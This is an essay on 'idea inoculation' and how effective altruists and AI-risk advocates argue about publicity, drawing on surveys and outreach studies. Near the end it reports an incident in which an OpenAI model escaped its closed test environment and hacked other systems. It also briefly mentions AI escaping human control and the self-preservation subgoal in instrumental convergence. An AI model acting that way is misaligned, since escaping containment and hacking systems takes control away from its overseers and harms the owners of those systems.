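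Tormala and Petty's results suggest that an easy precaution for anyone who has to give a short or rough account is to admit that it is one. The students who thought they had seen only weak arguments remained open to better ones. Listeners who believe the admission should also be less likely to infer that no better argument exists. Obermaier and Koch advise leaving weak arguments out altogether, but this is hard because speakers often do not know which of their arguments will seem weak.

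One LessWrong reader suggested checking whether everyone has the time and attention to discuss a subject properly, and if not, postponing the discussion and explaining that the delay is for the sake of the idea, not to avoid a confrontation. Another reader wanted listeners to put off meeting an idea until they can evaluate it seriously, which would guard against both believing it too easily and dismissing it too quickly. However, many postponed conversations never happen. The advice also suits only ideas that people are unlikely to meet elsewhere. Nobody can ensure, for example, that a child first hears of evolution from a biologist.

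When listeners hear a bad argument for an idea, they can ask who chose it. They can learn a lot about what the idea's best advocates could say if the argument came from a leading advocate with plenty of time, but little if it came from an opponent or from a schoolmate who half remembers a lesson. Sloman pointed out that one way to undermine an opposing position might be to emphasise its weakest argument.

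Advocates can also use the term as an excuse. If someone hears the good version and still says no, the advocate can always blame an earlier bad one, since almost everyone has heard a bad version of any well-known idea. But in the example with Ann, a listener who ends at 0.5 has given both arguments their proper weight. The advocate should apply the same arithmetic to the idea itself. In that example, advocates of unsound ideas give weak arguments three times as often as advocates of sound ones, so an idea whose supporters nearly always argue badly may be wrong. Asking the listener to describe the idea and say what is wrong with it is a fairer test than guessing what she heard before. If her description is accurate and her objection applies to the good version, the advocate needs to answer it, wherever she first heard of the idea.

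## The argument over publicity in effective altruism and AI risk

Effective altruists try to do the most good they can, and they have reached many conclusions that sound odd without the reasoning behind them. They have long argued about how widely to spread these ideas and who should explain them. Idea inoculation gives them one reason to avoid newspaper coverage. They have other reasons too, some of which would hold even if idea inoculation did not exist.

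### Awareness and inclination

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015) describes each person by two quantities. **Awareness** is how much they know about a movement, and **inclination** is how favourably they feel towards it, or would feel if they knew more. Publicity, such as a widely reported stunt, makes many people aware. Advocacy, such as a persuasive opinion piece, reaches fewer people but improves their inclination.

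The better choice depends on whether the public will eventually agree about the movement. If nearly everyone will support it once they know about it, as with taking lead out of consumer products, publicity wins that support sooner. If the public will end up divided, as it is over abortion, a small change in how people feel about the movement can matter more than many years of faster growth. Cotton-Barratt thought effective altruism would probably divide the public.

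Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, gains ten a day and will level off at a million. A controversial stunt would bring in 300 people at once but permanently put off 1 per cent of potential supporters. At its current size, the movement would gain 300 people and lose 100. The stunt would also bring all future growth forward by thirty days, which adds about 81,000 person-years of work (990,000 future members × 30 days). But the movement would level off 10,000 people short, and about eight years after that it would have lost more work than it gained. Counting the first twenty years after growth levels off, Cotton-Barratt concludes that the stunt loses more than twice as much work as it gains.

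This result depends on the 1 per cent never changing their minds. When Cotton-Barratt roughly allowed for opinions fading over time and as they spread to new people, the value of improving one person's opinion fell by three quarters. How long a bad impression lasts therefore matters a great deal, but the model includes no evidence on it.

The model doesn't depend on idea inoculation either. The 1 per cent may have understood the movement and disliked it, or copied their neighbours' opinion. Cotton-Barratt comes closest to idea inoculation when advising the movement to win over good communicators early, so that people first hear of it from someone eloquent and well regarded.

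### Fidelity

Two years later, Kerry Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, argued that some ways of spreading ideas ruin them. In the game of telephone, children whisper a message down a line and laugh at what comes out at the end. If they wrote it down instead, most of it would survive. **Fidelity** is how much of an idea's detail and nuance survives a given way of spreading it, and Vaughan judges it by four things:

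- breadth, or how many ideas there is room for
- depth, or how much nuance each idea can have
- environment, or whether people are in a setting where they might change their minds
- feedback, or whether the speaker can find out what went wrong and adjust the message

A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four. A long private conversation does well on all of them.

Vaughan's main example is "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The full argument covers who would otherwise have taken the job and whether the donor would do more good by working on a problem directly. One early promoter published a 15-page philosophy paper about it, but newspapers and magazines ran headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The promoters had known that some distortion was likely, but agreed to interviews because the articles would reach far more people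 than the paper.

Vaughan was writing for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences. The Centre had once made mass media central to its work, but it turned towards books, podcasts, academic research and in-person meetings. Its *Models of Community Building* gives the same advice and adds that inclination seems harder to change than awareness, so the Centre concentrates on informing people who are already well disposed.

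### Where the argument needs idea inoculation

The headlines alone show that the press distorted earning to give. Vaughan can show that this does harm without relying on idea inoculation, because some readers will like the distorted version. Someone who joins a bank after reading that banking is how to save the world may be making a mistake that the philosophy paper would have prevented. A movement's ideas may also weaken over time if enough people join because of a simplified version, though Vaughan was unsure how serious this danger is.

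Idea inoculation matters for readers who dislike what they read. If it doesn't occur, they are no harder to persuade than before, and a good explanation could still win them over later. Vaughan makes the stronger claim that careless publicity may reduce the number of people who could ever accept the ideas. For that to happen, some readers who would have liked an accurate account must no longer be willing to accept one after reading a bad one.

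Even then, the damage depends on how many readers would ever have heard a good explanation. Suppose an article wins over 10 of its 1,000 readers and lowers the share of the rest who would accept a good explanation from 30 per cent to 20. If one in twenty of the rest later hears a good explanation, the movement loses about 5 potential supporters, fewer than the 10 it gained. If half of them do, it loses about 50. Idea inoculation is therefore a better argument against careless publicity at a university with an active student group than in a national newspaper, most of whose readers will never meet an effective altruist.

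### The case against silence

The main reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, came from an activist who had used social media in political campaigns for more than six years. The activist agreed that Twitter is a poor place to explain a complicated idea, but argued that people will discuss effective altruism there anyway. If its organisations stay away, newcomers will hear about it from critics or from supporters who have misunderstood it. The activist compared this to meeting someone who has already heard about you from a mutual acquaintance. If the description was bad enough, they may not try to get to know you.

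This reply uses idea inoculation as an argument for publicity. If a poor first explanation does lasting harm, it matters a great deal who explains the idea first, and staying silent leaves that to others. In the example above, suppose nine in ten of the readers who later hear a good explanation would have heard a poor one from someone else first. If a second poor version does no further harm, the article loses about 5 supporters instead of 50, and publishing it is worthwhile again.

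The activist had no figures showing that official accounts reach people before the critics do. Those accounts might mostly reach people who would otherwise have heard nothing. The activist's reply is stronger for ideas that are already famous than for ideas that hardly anyone outside the movement discusses.

Vaughan later relaxed the advice for effective giving. The founder of a new organisation had argued that slightly inaccurate press coverage is often better than none for a group promoting it. Vaughan agreed, explaining that the original article had left out how much harm each misunderstanding would do. Effective giving is close to what people already believe about charity, which Yudkowsky would call a short inferential distance, and earlier attempts to spread it had caused no particular trouble. Another commenter, asked for counterexamples, could think of only one. It came from a private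 conversation, which was supposed to be the safest method, and had probably affected one person's donations.

### The proposed trial

In 2021, a member of an Oxford discussion group on building the movement proposed an experiment to test whether idea inoculation happens. If it does, the member argued, the movement should discourage its newest and least informed members from promoting it. The member also noted that much of the existing research seemed to use messages containing refutations, as McGuire's did, whereas a clumsy student speaker would inoculate people by accident.

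Undergraduates would first say how far they agreed with some core ideas of effective altruism, such as that some charities are much more effective than others. Each would then hear a highly rated speaker on effective altruism, a poorly rated one, or a speaker on an unrelated topic. Two weeks later, the researchers would divide each group among the same three kinds of talk and ask everyone again how convinced they were. In one variation, the students would also receive money that they could keep or donate, to test whether their actions matched their answers.

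The design has nine groups, but the comparison between Ann and Ben needs only two. In one, students hear the poor speaker and then the good one. In the other, they hear the unrelated speaker before the good one. If the effect were as large as the advantage of refutations in the Dutch replication of McGuire, a study with about 90 students in each group, which a university psychology department could run, would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

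The researchers would have to count the students who did not come back. Someone who finds the first talk silly may skip the second, so an analysis of only those who attended both would leave out the people who were most inoculated. The researchers would also need to distinguish bad speaking from bad arguments, since a speaker can get a poor rating for mumbling.

The proposal suggested that the people the movement most wants to recruit might be unusually thorough thinkers who would see past a bad presentation. If so, idea inoculation could be real among undergraduates in general but matter little for recruitment. Nobody appears to have published results from such a trial.

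### What AI researchers have already heard

The argument over publicity now mostly concerns the risk that advanced AI could escape human control or cause human extinction. The people who worried about this, many of them effective altruists, had another reason to avoid attention. According to Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*, they feared that publicity would start a race to build the technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) did help inspire the founding of OpenAI. That kind of harm is unrelated to idea inoculation, since OpenAI's founders took the risk seriously and drew their own conclusion about what to do.

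The main studies of outreach about AI risk either test single messages or record what people already think. None of them tests whether hearing a poor explanation first makes people less receptive to a good one, so their evidence on idea inoculation is indirect.

Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in machine learning, reports in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) that many academics initially thought AI safety meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. If the inoculation claim is right, this misunderstanding should have made them more likely to dismiss an accurate account of AI safety. But Hobbhahn found that it usually took little time to clear up, and that most listeners stayed curious and asked questions.

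The academics disliked alarm, however. They were less likely to take Hobbhahn seriously after an opening about human extinction than after one about a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing how an AI system reaches its answers. Hobbhahn also hoped that a sensible first conversation would make academics less likely to find the field crazy the next time they encountered it. That would be idea inoculation in reverse, but nobody followed up with the academics to see whether it happened. Professors were more dismissive than students, which might reflect earlier bad encounters, though Hobbhahn suggests other causes, including their investment in their own research and long experience of AI falling short of what was promised.

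For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. About 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term means the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as keeping themselves running, whatever their final goal. The experts who were least familiar with such terms were the least worried. Field suggests that many had met only cartoonish versions of the argument, like *The Terminator*.

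That would fit idea inoculation, but so would several other explanations. People who find the risk implausible have little reason to read about it. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and worry more about the risk. The relationship is also weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate the risks, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Field did not ask which versions of the argument the experts had heard.

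Each expert also read one of four short passages, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. None produced a clear change of opinion. One expert compared the reasoning in the assigned passage to that of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist known for extrapolating trends in computing power, and another complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". These comments come closest in the survey to showing idea inoculation, because both readers judged the passage partly by what they had read before. They may also have been right about the passage, since an argument that extrapolates a trend deserves the same objection whoever makes it.

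Field also cites Vael Gates, who interviewed about 100 AI experts in 2022 and reported that machine-learning researchers prefer technical readings written for people like themselves over philosophical ones. This finding matches Hobbhahn's experience and helps with choosing a first reading, but it doesn't show what happens to people who start with the wrong one.

### Tests on the public

Members of the public seem easier to persuade. Noah Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, gave 100 Americans one of four short readings on AI risk. Afterward, 79 said the reading had made them more concerned and two said it had made them less concerned. A story about humans gradually losing control scored best, but the differences between the readings could easily be due to chance. The result is weak evidence even of persuasion, since there was no control group, the participants judged for themselves whether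 they had changed, and 20 of them were Wilson's friends and relatives. Wilson did not test whether one reading makes people more receptive to the next, leaving that question for later.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment, which asked 815 people for their views before and after they read about AI. Some read articles in which AI systems "think" and "make decisions", and others read the same articles without such language. The wording, which critics say misleads people, made little or no difference to their views on matters such as losing control of AI or who is to blame when it does harm. A further 97 people read three unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI to nuclear weapons, and their views changed substantially. So at least one kind of inaccuracy that worries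 specialists does little immediate harm, and a frightening text can change the views of people who have to read it to the end.

Prior exposure comes into the survey by Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares is co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes and then answered questions and objections. Before and after, 89 people in the audience estimated the probability that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad:

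| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The more people had already heard about the arguments, the less the talk changed their views. People who have heard a great deal have probably heard the good arguments too, and hearing them again should change little, so this pattern need not be a sign of idea inoculation. Kestin and Soares did not ask about the quality of what people had heard. The event also had no control group, and anyone put off the subject by an earlier bad version was unlikely to attend. The audience's median estimate was already about 50 per cent before Soares spoke.

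### Whether the bluntest message does harm

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that most people are likely to dismiss a message as stark as the title of Soares's book. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend what they already believe. They also tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children mobilised people most, while those about extinction mobilised them least in every demographic group.

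However, a weak message is not necessarily harmful. To show harm, Trippenbach and colleagues would have to find that people who had heard warnings about extinction responded worse to a later, better argument than people who had not. Their review of opinion polls gives little sign of this. After years of prominent warnings, the share of people concerned about losing control of AI had stayed at around 60 per cent, although it might have risen without the warnings.

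Blunt messages have also won some people over. Transformer describes John Sherman, a video producer who knew nothing about AI until he came across a 2023 *TIME* article in which Yudkowsky predicted that everyone on Earth would die. Sherman now runs a group that warns the public about AI. His case also shows why some insiders fear popular campaigns. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, parted with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. The commentator Anton Leicht worries that a badly run mass movement would squander the field's reputation for expertise and the public's vague support for regulation. Transformer's article replies that the field's silence has already left the subject to industry lobbyists, populists and violent individuals, which is the activist's argument about Twitter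 on a larger scale.

Some people also fear that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi tested this with news headlines in three experiments involving 10,800 people and found no such distraction (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

Focus groups provide the most encouraging evidence for anyone who has already made a poor case. In July 2026, the research firm Engagious played conservative and liberal Americans a script that cited AI company heads' concern about catastrophic risks as a reason to worry. It did not persuade conservatives. The August script instead described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment and hacked other systems. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this had a sizeable persuasive effect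 and that risks which had seemed far-fetched now seemed real. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script, and it did not test what happens when the same person hears both versions.

The August groups, however, had already met a different kind of poor version, in science fiction. They brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, partly because the script described the danger as sounding like Hollywood. They still took a true story seriously after decades of films about murderous machines.

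The films also make it difficult to run a clean experiment on AI risk. It would need people like Ben, who had no earlier version in mind when they heard the good one, and only one of the 89 people in the Harvard survey had heard nothing about the arguments before. That audience had chosen to come and may not be typical, but most adults have probably seen a film about a machine that turns on its makers. Researchers could use a less familiar idea, or test whether one more bad explanation makes the idea even harder to accept for people who have already heard several.
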